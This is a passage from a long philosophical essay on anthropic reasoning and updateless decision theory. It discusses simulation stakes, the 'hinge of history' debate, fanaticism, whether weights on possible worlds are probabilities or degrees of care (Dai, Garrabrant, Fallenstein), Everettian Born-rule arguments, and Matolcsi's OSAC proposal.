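If the stakes on the original Earth are high enough, an agent can largely ignore the possibility that it is simulated. The people of a young civilisation may decide whether it ever spreads to other stars, and hardly anything inside one short simulation could matter as much. This reverses Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God, however doubtful, because so much would be at stake if God existed. Here the agent acts as if there are no godlike simulators, even though they probably exist, because more is at stake if they don't.

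A bolder argument is that simulated people should do the same things as the originals anyway. Two civilisations that can never communicate might still trade if each can predict what the other would do, which is called *acausal trade*. One of them could simulate the other's early history to find out whether it would become a worthwhile trading partner. If so, the simulators might give the simulated people some resources outside the simulation, in return for similar treatment wherever the positions are reversed. According to this argument, simulated people have most of their influence in simulations run for this purpose. To have something to offer, they must show that their civilisation would survive, settle a large region of space and keep control of it. If an AI had taken over, the simulators would trade with the AI instead.

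If this were right, the engineer's two settings would be the same and she would not need effective weights. But it is much more speculative than the weighting. It assumes that simulators want to trade, that their trading simulations matter more than all those they run for science, entertainment or reasons we can't imagine, and that they reward the same conduct that is best on the original Earth. Someone who doubts any of this can still rely on the higher stakes of the original, as long as there are not too many copies.

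### Tomasik's reply

There may well be too many simulations, because a civilisation with a larger future can also simulate its past more often. Tomasik bases his case for short-term help on this. He compares turning lawns into gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer, with campaigning against detailed simulations of nature, which might prevent much more suffering in the far future. For simplicity, he treats the first as having only short-term effects and the second as having only long-term ones. If the simulations end soon, the campaign helps only on the original Earth, while the gravel also prevents suffering in every simulation that includes the insects.

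Let E be the amount of experience on an original planet in the near term, and N the amount that an average civilisation will go on to create, both measured in years of human-like experience. F is the fraction of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets at Earth's present stage. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future, for instance because it may be more intense, and D is a discount for how hard that is to do. For each original planet,

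- long-term help is worth N × T × D,
- short-term help is worth E + N × F,

and the ratio of the first to the second is

T × D / (E/N + F).

Without simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger. With simulations, the ratio cannot exceed T × D / F, because doubling N doubles both what the campaign could achieve and the number of simulated lawns.

Tomasik roughly estimates T at 10,000, D at one thousandth and F at one millionth. On these estimates, long-term help is ten million times as valuable as short-term help. Without the simulations, it would be 10³¹ times as valuable if E/N is 10⁻³⁰. He concludes that the far future probably still matters more, though by much less than people assume, and that the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

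With Tomasik's values of T and D, however, no number of simulations could reverse the result. T × D is 10 and F cannot be more than 1, so long-term help would be about ten times as valuable even if civilisations did nothing but simulate planets like Earth. Short-term help is more valuable only if T × D is smaller than F. That could happen if far-future experience were no more intense than ours and D were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand. Tomasik reached a thousandth by allowing a factor of ten for the difficulty of telling whether such work does good or harm, and a factor of a hundred mainly for the chance that later generations undo it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how predictably anyone can affect the distant future, which theories of self-location do not address.

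The theory does matter when the agent is unsure whether anyone runs simulations. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to there being no simulations and 1/2 to Tomasik's figure for F.

| How the agent reasons | Advantage of long-term help |
|---|---|
| As one person, with SSA odds | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| As one person, with SIA odds | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Updatelessly, adding up the good done by all copies | 2 × 10⁷ |

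The SSA agent thinks there is an even chance that it is on the original Earth with no simulations, where the campaign would have its full effect. It counts its gravel as helping on at most one Earth. The updateless agent also counts the gravel on every simulated Earth, so it gives short-term help a huge value even if simulations are only fairly likely. Lowering the probability of simulations to 1% raises the advantage of long-term help only to about a billion.

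One of the objections Tomasik considers is that a thousand identical experiences matter no more than one, so giving the same help in a thousand simulations does no more good than giving it in one. He thinks this view is wrong, and cites Bostrom's reply that in an infinite universe every possible experience already occurs somewhere, so on this view nobody could change how much suffering there is.

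Some simulations may also leave out the beings the agent wants to help. Robin Hanson imagines one that contains only a party at the turn of the millennium, so that a single guest from the future can attend. If the guest walks out, the computer replaces the partygoers with people in the street. A donation to a distant country would help nobody in such a simulation. Tomasik does not count such simulations in F. Removing insects might backfire, because it could reduce the computing power each simulation needs and allow the simulators to run more of them.

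### Is it suspicious to live at a crucial time?

The stakes on the original Earth are this high only if its inhabitants can still affect a vast future. Some philosophers think we should be suspicious of any evidence that we are in such a special position.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, examines the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures influence by the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it, which is close to what "stakes" means here. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, SSA gives a prior probability of one in a million trillion that we are among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the prior is one in a hundred million.

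Raising even the second figure to one in ten would take evidence favouring the claim by about ten million to one. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one, and he doubts that informal arguments about the future are much stronger. He also calls the claim "fishy". People who seem to be among the most influential in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

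Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) starts from a similar prior but draws a gloomier conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people live through a dangerous period in which they could affect humanity's survival, and nobody else is as important. They are 10% of all humans if humanity goes extinct after 100 billion people, but only 0.01% if it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion. Someone who is 95% confident of survival, then updates under SSA on being one of those 10 billion, ends up 1.9% confident.

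Mogensen argues that SIA cannot help her avoid the conclusion, because its extra weight on larger populations has already cancelled the evidence she gets from knowing "I am here now", and using it again would be double counting. She can instead avoid the conclusion by deciding that she has almost no power over the long-run future, which would make her unimportant. He leans towards that response.

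Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, does not accept MacAskill's version, though. He objects that it assumes a long future, whereas people who call our time crucial usually mean that humanity might not survive it. If we don't know how many people are to come, under SSA we must work out the probability of being among the million most influential people for each possible number, then average the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. The prior probability is then at least one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

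An updateless agent does not need either prior. It chooses a policy for the observation "this seems to be a crucial time", and the policy takes effect only where the agent would observe that. The trillions who know they live later will not follow it. In Mogensen's example, the same 10 billion people follow the policy whether or not humanity survives, so the agent keeps its original weights of 5% and 95%. A larger future does not make the crucial time less likely, and it may raise the stakes.

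The agent still needs a prior on whether such influential locations exist. MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion doesn't provide it, because every history with a trillion trillion people contains a million who are the most influential, whether or not they are far more influential than everyone else. The agent must also estimate how often people wrongly think they are among that million. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a minister of the Qin dynasty, who told his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If acting on such an impression loses 1 wherever someone has it and gains 1,000,000 where it is correct, the policy is worthwhile so long as there are fewer than about a million false impressions for each correct one. The agent should count only people whose decisions are correlated with its own, which probably excludes Li Si. Simulated copies can have false impressions too,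 and Tomasik expects simulators to take a special interest in crucial periods.

MacAskill's practical question is whether people who want to improve the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. An agent cannot answer it from effective weights alone. Suppose the agent puts a measure of 1/1,000 on crucial worlds, where £1 spent now does 1,000,000 units of good, and that £1 does 1 unit in all others. The crucial worlds then have about 99.9% of the effective weight for money spent now. But at 5% interest, £1 grows to about £17,000 in 200 years. If each of those pounds does 1 unit of good, investing is worth about 17,000 units and spending now is worth about 1,001. The agent should invest unless it puts a measure of more than about 1.7% on the crucial worlds.

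Some of MacAskill's other arguments concern the stakes, so refusing to update on one's location does not answer them. He thinks people become more influential as knowledge improves. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on good works. Our successors may be wiser still. Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. For example, MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as an investment, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as spending.

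However, MacAskill grants that our time is unusual, because humanity still lives on one planet and the economy is growing faster than it can for long. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output. He thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

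### Could a very unlikely world decide everything?

An agent that multiplies measure by stakes can end up caring almost only about a very unlikely world. A world with a measure of one in a trillion outweighs an ordinary one if its stakes are more than a trillion times higher. This is a form of *fanaticism*, which *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines as the view that any good outcome is worth giving up for a tiny chance of some vastly greater good, and any bad outcome is worth accepting to avoid a tiny chance of some vastly greater disaster.

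Suppose a stranger asks for £5 and promises to use magic powers to help N people. If the agent's probability that he is telling the truth falls more slowly than N rises, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Hanson suggested making the probability fall in proportion to N, because very few people can solely control what happens to so many others. An updateless agent can't apply this penalty directly, because the penalty depends on who the agent is likely to be.

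Tomasik, drawing on Yudkowsky, gets a similar result by counting copies. A universe with room for N extra people also has room for many copies of the agent who meet liars or are dreaming. Suppose there is one false offer for every thousand people a true offer would help. Then always paying costs about £5 per thousand people helped, however large N is, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But £5 to help a thousand people is still a bargain, so the agent should refuse only if false offers are much more common than that. Its decision still depends mostly on the largest worlds, and it has to estimate what happens in them.

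Bounded utility limits this domination. If the best and worst possible histories differ in utility by B, then worlds with a total measure of m can change the difference in expected utility between two policies by at most m × B. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), which never quite reaches 1. Saving one life for certain has an expected utility of about a millionth. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives has an expected utility of about a billionth, so the agent should save the one life. An agent that maximized the expected number of lives saved would take the gamble, which saves a thousand lives on average.

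Under this bound on utility, how much the agent should give up to save someone depends on what happens to people far away whom it cannot affect. If a billion other lives in the same world are already safe, saving one more adds only about a millionth as much utility as it would if none were. Russell discusses an argument for fanaticism by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that appeals to this kind of strange dependence on space and time, and finds it unpersuasive. The bound also makes effective weights harder to use, because the stakes at one location now change with what happens at the others. It does not consistently favour either the far future or the present, since short-term help repeated across a vast number of simulations also approaches the limit.

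A bound can also be too high to make much practical difference. If the agent replaces the 1,000,000 in its formula with 10¹⁵, a trillion lives are worth nearly a trillion times as much as one, so it should take the gamble after all. The agent has to choose that number by deciding how much it values very large amounts of good.

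## Is the weight on a world a fact about reality or a preference?

So far the weights on worlds have come from fair coins or from assumptions, such as a weight of 1/1,000 on worlds where this is a crucial time. An updateless agent needs a weight for every world, and it is unclear what that weight represents. It might be how likely the world is, how real it is, or how much the agent cares about what happens there.

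### Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai set out four meanings that he had considered or accepted at one time or another.

| What the weight on a world expresses | What Dai finds wrong with it |
|---|---|
| How likely it is that this world is the only real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about how that comes about. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also be very lucky to be alive. |
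| How likely I am to be in this world, if all of them are real | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
| How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| How much I care about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about more. |

There may be infinitely many worlds, in which case the weights cannot all be equal. If there is one world for every whole number, equal weights add up to infinity when each is above zero, and to zero when each is zero. One reader suggested treating the worlds as points on a line and spreading the weight evenly along it, as calculus allows. But what counts as even depends on how we label the worlds. If we label them with the numbers from 0 to 1 and spread the weight evenly, half of it falls below 0.5.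 If we then relabel each world with the square of its number, that half falls below 0.25, so the same weighting no longer looks even.

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four readings. The starting weights should express total ignorance, yet anyone could learn something by looking at them. Even the universal distribution, which favours worlds that a short program can produce, depends on which kind of computer runs the programs. The problem remains even if we are not totally ignorant at the start because evolution has built useful information into our genes. We can trust that information only if evolution worked rather like a Bayesian who learns from experience, and such a Bayesian would also have needed starting weights.

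Dai leaned towards the view that the weights express how much he cares about each world, because people may have arbitrary values. This view also fits UDT well, since the agent multiplies each weight by a utility, and choices reveal only the product. He was not certain, and he admitted that the view might just add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

Dai's weight on a world is how much a given gain or loss counts if it happens in that world. Someone who weights heads and tails equally minds losing £1 after heads exactly as much as losing £1 after tails. Someone who gave heads no weight would stake everything on tails, because she wouldn't care about losing the bet in the half of the worlds where the coin lands heads. One reader objected that a man who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't give zero probability to dying today, or he would happily step in front of a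 bus. But that objection uses "caring about a world" to mean wanting that world to be actual instead of another.

*Shock Level 5*, another LessWrong post, applies this to a chocolate bar that might turn into a hamster. If every possible world is real, the bar certainly does so somewhere. A person buying chocolate can still ignore this because she cares very little about such complicated worlds.

### Caring about simple worlds

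*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark 2007) argued that our physical world is an abstract mathematical structure. Many LessWrong writers discuss a version of this idea in which every such structure exists just as ours does, and call the whole collection the Tegmark IV multiverse. Scott Garrabrant, one of these writers, believes this multiverse exists but denies that any part of it exists more, or is more likely, than another. He just cares more about worlds with simple laws.

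Garrabrant also cares about worlds that nobody will ever see. If a set of simple mathematical rules, followed for long enough, would produce a civilisation, he hopes that its people flourish, even if no computer ever runs the rules. His hope would be weaker if the rules took millions of bits to state.

An agent with these preferences behaves quite normally. Suppose it is deciding whether to wear a helmet tomorrow in case purple pumpkins fall from the sky. In one world, the laws of physics continue as before. In the other, they are the same except for the pumpkins, which take 30 extra bits to describe. If each extra bit halves the agent's concern, it gives the pumpkin world about a billionth of the weight it gives the ordinary one. Wearing a helmet lowers utility by 1 in either world and prevents a loss of 1,000 if pumpkins fall. Weighted by the agent's concern, that benefit is only about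 a millionth, so the agent leaves the helmet at home. Someone who weighted the worlds equally but thought the pumpkin world a billion times less likely would make the same calculation and the same choice.

Benja Fallenstein (2014), writing as Benya in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, points out that on this view we probably live in a complicated world, because a huge number of complicated worlds look simple from inside. One such world has our laws of physics, except that somebody intervened long ago to stop orchids from evolving. Its physicists would discover the same simple laws as ours and wrongly assume that those laws alone had produced them, when the laws alone would have produced us, orchids included. The agent can accept that its world is probably complicated and still act as if it were simple, because that policy works best in the worlds it cares about most.

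Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, doubted that anyone really has such preferences. He thought that before Garrabrant knew about the problem of weighting worlds, he would have condemned valuing people less because they live under complicated laws as "physics racism". Garrabrant replied that he cares about all worlds equally, as far as anyone can. He imagines each world as an endless string of bits, in which the laws take up the beginning and the rest can be anything. Laws that take 10 bits begin one string in 1,024, and laws that take 20 bits begin about one in a million. Equal concern for every string therefore gives the shorter laws about a thousand times as much weight.

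This makes the preference look less like prejudice, but the choice of code is still arbitrary. The 20-bit laws might take only 10 bits in a different code. As with the worlds on a line, "equally" has no meaning until we choose a description.

### Why not care only about worlds where wishes come true?

One of Dai's readers thought the caring view would make rationality pointless. If no fact settles which world is real, why not care only about worlds where everything turns out as you want? There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many where your success depends on how much of your skin you have covered in red body paint.

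Dai replied that the reader could not simply choose to care in this way, because the right decision depends on the preferences a person actually has, and most people do care what happens in worlds where their wishes fail. He then asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he must already care more about the simple worlds, where that would be a bad idea. The reader agreed that this was a good point but still felt that his own past mattered, because wishing for things had not worked when he was younger. This objection concerns what an agent should expect to experience, which its preferences may not settle.

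Kokotajlo made a related objection that is harder to answer. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems where this is true. He could say that he cares more about those copies, and nobody could then fault his decisions. If one can defend any belief this way, Garrabrant's view gains no support from fitting ordinary behaviour.

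Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between the two cases. He compared his belief that simple worlds are important to his belief that killing is wrong. He cannot prove either from a neutral standpoint, but he doesn't think that changing his mind would make killing acceptable or simple worlds unimportant. This position is consistent, but Kokotajlo is right that it lacks the support a theory would gain by predicting the orderly world we find. Garrabrant chose his weights to suit the orderly world we already know.

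Kokotajlo also bet that Garrabrant would happily drop his preference if someone proved that simple worlds really exist more. Garrabrant agreed that an objective measure would replace his own, and that he would not add the two together and care twice as much about simplicity. This suggests that his preference for simple worlds is partly a substitute for an objective measure that he thinks does not exist.

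### Fallenstein's partial dissent

Fallenstein agrees with Garrabrant that the collection of worlds probably has no measure of existence and that simple worlds matter more. But Fallenstein discounts complicated worlds less steeply than their complexity would require.

To show this, Fallenstein imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. On the theory under discussion, this is about to happen in some worlds, but only complicated ones. One could act as if existence matters until hearing the voice, or seeing something equally disorderly, and only then switch to Garrabrant's view. This policy seems good to Fallenstein, because a simple world with a single strange event still seems to matter nearly as much as one without it. If concern fell strictly with complexity, the policy would be silly, because the worlds where anyone ever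 switches would have almost no weight.

Acting as if there were a measure of existence also insures against being wrong. Suppose Fallenstein is 90% confident that there is no such measure, and that this policy loses 1 unit of value if there is none and gains 100 if there is one. The expected loss is 0.9 and the expected gain is 10. Fallenstein therefore wants to keep investigating other theories, including the possibility that the idea of "all possible programs" is incoherent, so that some experiences we can imagine are mathematically impossible.

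Garrabrant thought risk aversion might explain part of the difference. A million repetitions of one good thing seem worth less than a million different good things, so people may not want to give all their concern to the simplest worlds. But he suspected that this intuition comes from life inside a single world and misleads us when we compare separate ones.

Dai doubted that simplicity is what people care about. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so any rule it contains for dividing its concern among worlds must have a finite description. The universal distribution gives every world at least a fixed fraction of the weight that such a rule would give it. An agent that used the universal distribution would therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it had the wrong values. Dai warned against treating the distribution as an ideal, because it may distract us from finding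 out what our values are.

### Branches of a quantum world

Philosophers of quantum mechanics have most fully developed the idea that weights measure concern. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed an interpretation in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe with its own copy of the observer. Under the Born rule, the chance of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude. But if every outcome is certain to happen, it is hard to see what a chance of 80% could mean.

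In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that the weight on a branch is a *caring measure*, which expresses how much a rational person should care about the copy of herself in that branch. A person who accepts Everett's picture and is about to measure a particle's spin has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves adopts Derek Parfit's view that caring about one's own future is just caring about later people with the right connections to oneself. After a measurement there are several such people, so the person measuring has to weigh their interests against one another.

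In Greaves's example, you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. If you don't, neither gets anything. Count olives as −1, nothing as 0 and chocolate as 1, and suppose that spin-up has a weight of 0.2 and spin-down 0.8. Signing is worth −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so you should sign. Someone who believed in a single future would do the same sum, but would say that chocolate was more likely. On Greaves's view, you sign because you care more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

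This leaves open why anyone should use squared amplitudes rather than other weights. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality requires them. Wallace's *Everettian Rationality* (2003) defended the argument and made its assumptions explicit. The argument goes roughly as follows for a measurement in which outcome A has a squared amplitude of 1/3 and outcome B has 2/3.

1. If all the branches have equal amplitudes, the agent should weight them equally, because the situation is symmetrical.
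2. Let the particle interact with a second system before the measurement, so that B comes in two versions, B1 and B2, and the three branches have equal amplitudes. Each then gets a weight of 1/3.
3. B occurs in two of these three branches, so its weight is 2/3.
4. The agent should not mind how the apparatus makes the measurement. B's weight is therefore also 2/3 when there is no second system and only one B branch.

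Similar steps cover other fractions, and a further argument extends the result to amplitudes whose squares are not fractions. The argument from symmetry depends on Everett's picture, because if only one outcome happened, that alone would make it different from the rest.

This result would require two rational people with the same evidence to agree on the weights. That makes it much stronger than Savage's theorem for ordinary choices, which lets them disagree about the chance of rain.

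### Why counting branches fails

The obvious alternative is to care about every successor equally, since all are equally real. Someone who does so will reject step 4. If she measures the particle directly, she expects one A branch and one B branch and gives each a weight of 1/2. If she uses the second system, she expects one A branch and two B branches, so she gives B a weight of 2/3. She therefore cares how the apparatus works, because it affects how many successors she has. Greaves thinks this is reasonable, and that simply insisting on step 4 begs the question.

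She rejects equal weighting for a different reason, which is that branches have no definite number. They separate through *decoherence*, a gradual physical process that stops them from interfering with one another, so there is no exact point at which one branch becomes two. A physicist can divide the universe into branches more or less finely without making a mistake. That choice can change the count enormously while hardly changing the total squared amplitude of each outcome. *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds* quotes Wallace calling the number of worlds "a non-question".

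The table shows B's weight in the same measurement when we describe B's branch more finely and leave A as one branch.

| Rule for weighting branches | B as one branch | B as two equal branches | B as four equal branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Use squared amplitude | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Square that number again, then rescale | 4/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Only the middle row stays the same. In quantum mechanics, at least, powers other than the square give answers that depend on how finely someone chose to describe the branches. This is also a reason to doubt that the Ebborians, the flat beings in the parable, are free to replace the square of each world's thickness with a cube.

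Greaves doesn't think this proves the Born rule. She proposes accepting the rule as close to a basic principle of rational concern, supported by the lack of any other systematic rule that works. She compares the rule to self-interest. If someone asks why you should care about the person who will wake up tomorrow with your memories, your best answer may be that this is what self-interest is.

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), Wallace gave a new version of the argument and concluded that the Born rule is the only rational strategy in Everett's universe. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), in a passage evidently added later, counts ten assumptions in this proof. Four concern which acts are available, two are general principles of rationality, and four apply specifically to branching. The proof derives squared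 amplitude rather than assuming it. But the 2008 paper objects that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the rule, and that the question is whether to grant them.

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) rejects Wallace's conclusion about rationality because of faults in his concepts and axioms. It also raises the worry that his argument is circular. Wallace relies on decoherence to identify the branches, but decoherence only makes interference between them very small. Ignoring a very small amplitude may already require assuming that small amplitudes matter little.

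### Could a rational person weigh the branches differently?

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects more generally that rationality is about how to pursue what one cares about, whatever that is. If Everett is right, the whole array of branches is something new to care about. Wanting to maximize the weighted sum of what happens in them is one preference about that array, and someone with a different preference would be irrational to act on it.

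He also thinks reasonable people might well have a different preference. Suppose a shark bites off your right leg, and a clinic offers to replace it with a copy of your left. There is a small risk that you will lose the other leg too, but you accept. Then you learn that the surgeons will copy your whole body and take the leg from the copy. You will leave with two legs, and a second person who remembers signing the consent form will wake up with none. Price finds this much more troubling than the risk, even if the second person is in a branch with very low weight.

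When we take an ordinary risk, we can mostly ignore the person who would suffer because we are confident that he will never exist, but in Everett's universe he certainly does. Price therefore sees choosing among branches as like choosing how to treat a group of people, and many of us don't make such choices by adding up benefits. A parent might prefer leaving $1,000 to each of seven children to leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, although nobody would be worse off under the second will. An Everettian might similarly refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum. Or she might buy lottery tickets because she is glad that one successor will be rich, even if the rest are slightly poorer.

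Greaves replied that the people in the branches are all the agent's future selves, so the choice is more like ordinary prudence than like dividing goods among different people. Price answered that decision theory does not depend on this distinction. A dying man can choose rationally between futures he won't live to see, based on what he cares about when he chooses. If he cares about several people equally, learning that he will later become one of them need not change his decision.

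Greaves's other reply is stronger. Even in a single world, a person could have arbitrary preferences among gambles without contradicting herself, such as taking one bet and refusing another with the same prizes and chances. We call such preferences irrational because they break axioms that we find compelling. Greaves argues that if we may demand more than consistency there, we may also demand it of preferences about branches. Price responds that the cases differ, because in a single world the unrealised outcomes of a gamble are not real things that anyone could care about.

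Price also argues that believers in ordinary chance are better off than Everettians. David Papineau had pointed out that philosophers have no agreed explanation of why chances should guide our choices, so Everettians could stipulate that squared amplitudes should guide theirs. Price replies that a probability is a guide to acting under uncertainty, as a map of drinking water is a guide for the thirsty, so there is nothing left to explain. He thinks Everettians must first show that they face anything like uncertainty.

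Rules against harming any successor have their own problem. Almost any act has a disastrous result in some branch, and even crossing the road gets a few successors hit by a bus. A rule that no successor may fall below a minimum would therefore forbid almost everything, unless it ignored branches with very little weight, and then weight would matter after all. *How to Prove the Born Rule* (Wallace 2010) discusses a "distributive-justice rule" among other rivals, and Wallace had argued the year before that none of the rivals he considered is a valid alternative. Price grants that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy.

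UDT does not settle this dispute. If we count the whole branching universe as one world, the agent's utility function can rank complete arrays of branches in any order. It could add up weighted benefits, as Greaves recommends, or give priority to the worst-off successor. The woman with the vaccine buttons already cared about the combination of outcomes in two rooms. Price is therefore right that consistency alone does not require the Born weights. But anyone who wants a rule that adds up benefits across branches and doesn't depend on how finely we describe them has little choice except to use those weights.

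### Spreading concern over many distributions

No such symmetry narrows the choice of weights between worlds with entirely different laws. Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) proposes treating the weights as part of ethics and accepting that we don't yet know what they should be. He calls this OSAC (Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care). The agent divides its concern among many ways of distributing weight over worlds and moments, with a limit on the utility each distribution can contribute.

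One of his examples is a distribution over every point of space and time in the universe, with a discount of 1% per billion years from the Big Bang. Suppose he gives this distribution 2% of his concern. If people fill the whole universe with joy, he achieves that 2%. If he learns that nobody like him can influence much of the universe, he has to look to the other 98%. If he learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought, the most he can achieve from this distribution is still 2%. Now suppose a decision would raise the share of space filled with joy from 0.2% to 0.3% for a billion years, starting 13 billion years after the Big Bang. That period has about 0.9% of the distribution's weight, so the decision achieves 0.02 × 0.009 × 0.001, or about two ten-millionths, of everything he cares about.

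Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to mathematical simplicity. He also cares about the most dramatic worlds, the most beautiful ones, the worst ones and many others. He thinks Garrabrant's preference for simplicity is a kind of cheating, because the people who find it appealing have already seen how well simple physics works. Suppose God told Matolcsi from a burning bush that this was the most just of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles. Matolcsi thinks he shouldn't walk away just because he had already decided to care only about worlds with simple laws.

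He still acts fairly normally, because he also considers where he can make a difference. Our world looks simple and not especially dramatic. His actions here could help the most dramatic world only if some unlikely story were true, such as one in which a god raises its heirs in a dull universe before bringing them to an exciting one. He gives stories of this kind 0.1% of the weight of the worlds they concern, then divides by four because they are contrived. The 99.9% of his concern that is not about simplicity therefore shrinks to about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for simplicity.

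| What Matolcsi takes into account | Share of his influence that concerns the "mystical" distributions |
|---|---|
| Only how much he cares | 99.9% |
| The world looks simple | 20% |
| He seems to live at a crucial time | 10% |
| He has little idea how to help such worlds | 1% |

This is the same pattern as effective weights, though Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less made up. His figure for the unlikely stories also looks much like an ordinary probability estimate, so OSAC may not replace belief with concern as completely as he intends. In practice, the remaining 1% gives him a reason to cultivate virtue and perhaps call his grandparents more often.

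Matolcsi gives about one ten-thousandth of his influence to the possibility that some existing religion is true. Because the limits stop any distribution from contributing more than its share, the promise of an infinite reward cannot make that possibility determine all his decisions.

Matolcsi can also avoid some of SIA's extreme conclusions. Suppose scientists find two theories equally plausible. Both predict a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. Theory A allows life in all of them, and theory B in only one, though it doesn't predict which. SIA gives B odds of one in a million, because B predicts so few observers. Matolcsi instead considers three distributions: all inhabited worlds under either theory, inhabited worlds if A is true, and inhabited worlds if B is true. He weights the first distribution ten times as heavily as each of the others. Nearly all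 the inhabited worlds in that distribution belong to A, so B gets 1 part in 12, or 8.3%.

If theory B had correctly predicted the value of our constant, however, Matolcsi would bet on B with near certainty, whereas SIA would give it only even odds. All inhabited worlds in B's distribution have our constant, compared with only about one in a million in the other two distributions. Matolcsi finds these answers more sensible than SIA's, but they depend on his decision to care separately about life under each theory, which he would not do for two ways a coin might land.

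### Can the weights be wrong?

If a weight expresses how likely or how real a world is, someone can have the wrong weights, even if no observation ever reveals the mistake. If it expresses how much the agent cares about that world, it can't be false in that way, but the agent can still miscalculate what it implies, and a person can be mistaken about what she cares about. Dai thinks arguments can help here, because people don't have fixed, fully worked-out preferences and often change their minds about ethics for good reasons.

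Kokotajlo imagines that physicists become able to calculate what different measures of simplicity predict, and that before a huge collider experiment, society splits over which measure to use. Under Garrabrant's view, the side whose predictions fail can say that it is in a more complicated world than the ones it cares about most. It has learned something about its location but has no reason to think its weights were wrong. Kokotajlo considers this a serious problem, since experiments ought to be able to settle such disputes.

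If the weights are preferences, though, two people who weight worlds differently can find it easier to deal with each other. Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.8 to worlds where an experiment succeeds and 0.2 to worlds where it fails, while Bea does the reverse. They bet £100 at even odds, and each expects to gain £60 by her own weights. If only one world is real, one of them will lose £100. If all the worlds are real and the weights express concern, each is richer in the worlds she cares about most, so even the Bea who loses can be glad she made the bet.

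*PSA*, a recent post on LessWrong, argues that both views involve arbitrariness. Objective measures of simplicity depend on an arbitrary choice of computer, and it seems wrong for our probabilities to depend entirely on our preferences. The post suggests adding up what happens in every world without a measure, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the total may depend on the order in which we add the worlds, and the choice of order could be arbitrary too.

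An arbitrary starting point is a more serious fault in a belief than in a value. People can love their own children more than other children without showing that theirs are more important, but they need evidence to believe that theirs are taller. Dai's reading benefits from this difference, but it offers little help to someone who doesn't know how much to care about a world with different laws of physics. For branches that share the same laws, Greaves could at least show that most rival weightings fail. One of Dai's readers said he had never seen anyone even try to explain how to weigh worlds that obey quantum mechanics against worlds that don't.

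## How should weight be divided among the locations inside one world?

An agent can settle how much weight each world gets and still be unable to calculate a policy's score. Suppose it is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the world it gives the most weight is spatially infinite and contains infinitely many copies of it. Carrying an umbrella keeps infinitely many copies dry and needlessly burdens infinitely many others. If each copy gets the full weight of its world, as each of Beauty's wakings has so far, then the policy does infinite good and infinite harm, and its score is undefined.

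The problem remains even if every world is finite. Suppose that for every whole number n there is a world that takes n bits to describe and has 3ⁿ inhabited planets. If each extra bit halves a world's weight, that world has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and its planets contribute (3/2)ⁿ in total. This is about 58 when n is 10, and it grows without limit. The number of planets could grow much faster than this, because a slightly longer program can often produce an enormously larger number. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under simplicity weights of this kind, a computable utility function has finite expected values only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) lists ways to avoid this, including considering fewer hypotheses and using a utility function that no program can calculate, but de Blanc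 thinks a bound may be the simplest.

An agent can get a bound by limiting how good or bad any single moment can be, and then dividing each world's weight among the moments in it. The world with 3ⁿ planets can then contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ times the value of the best possible moment. But the agent needs a rule for dividing the weight.

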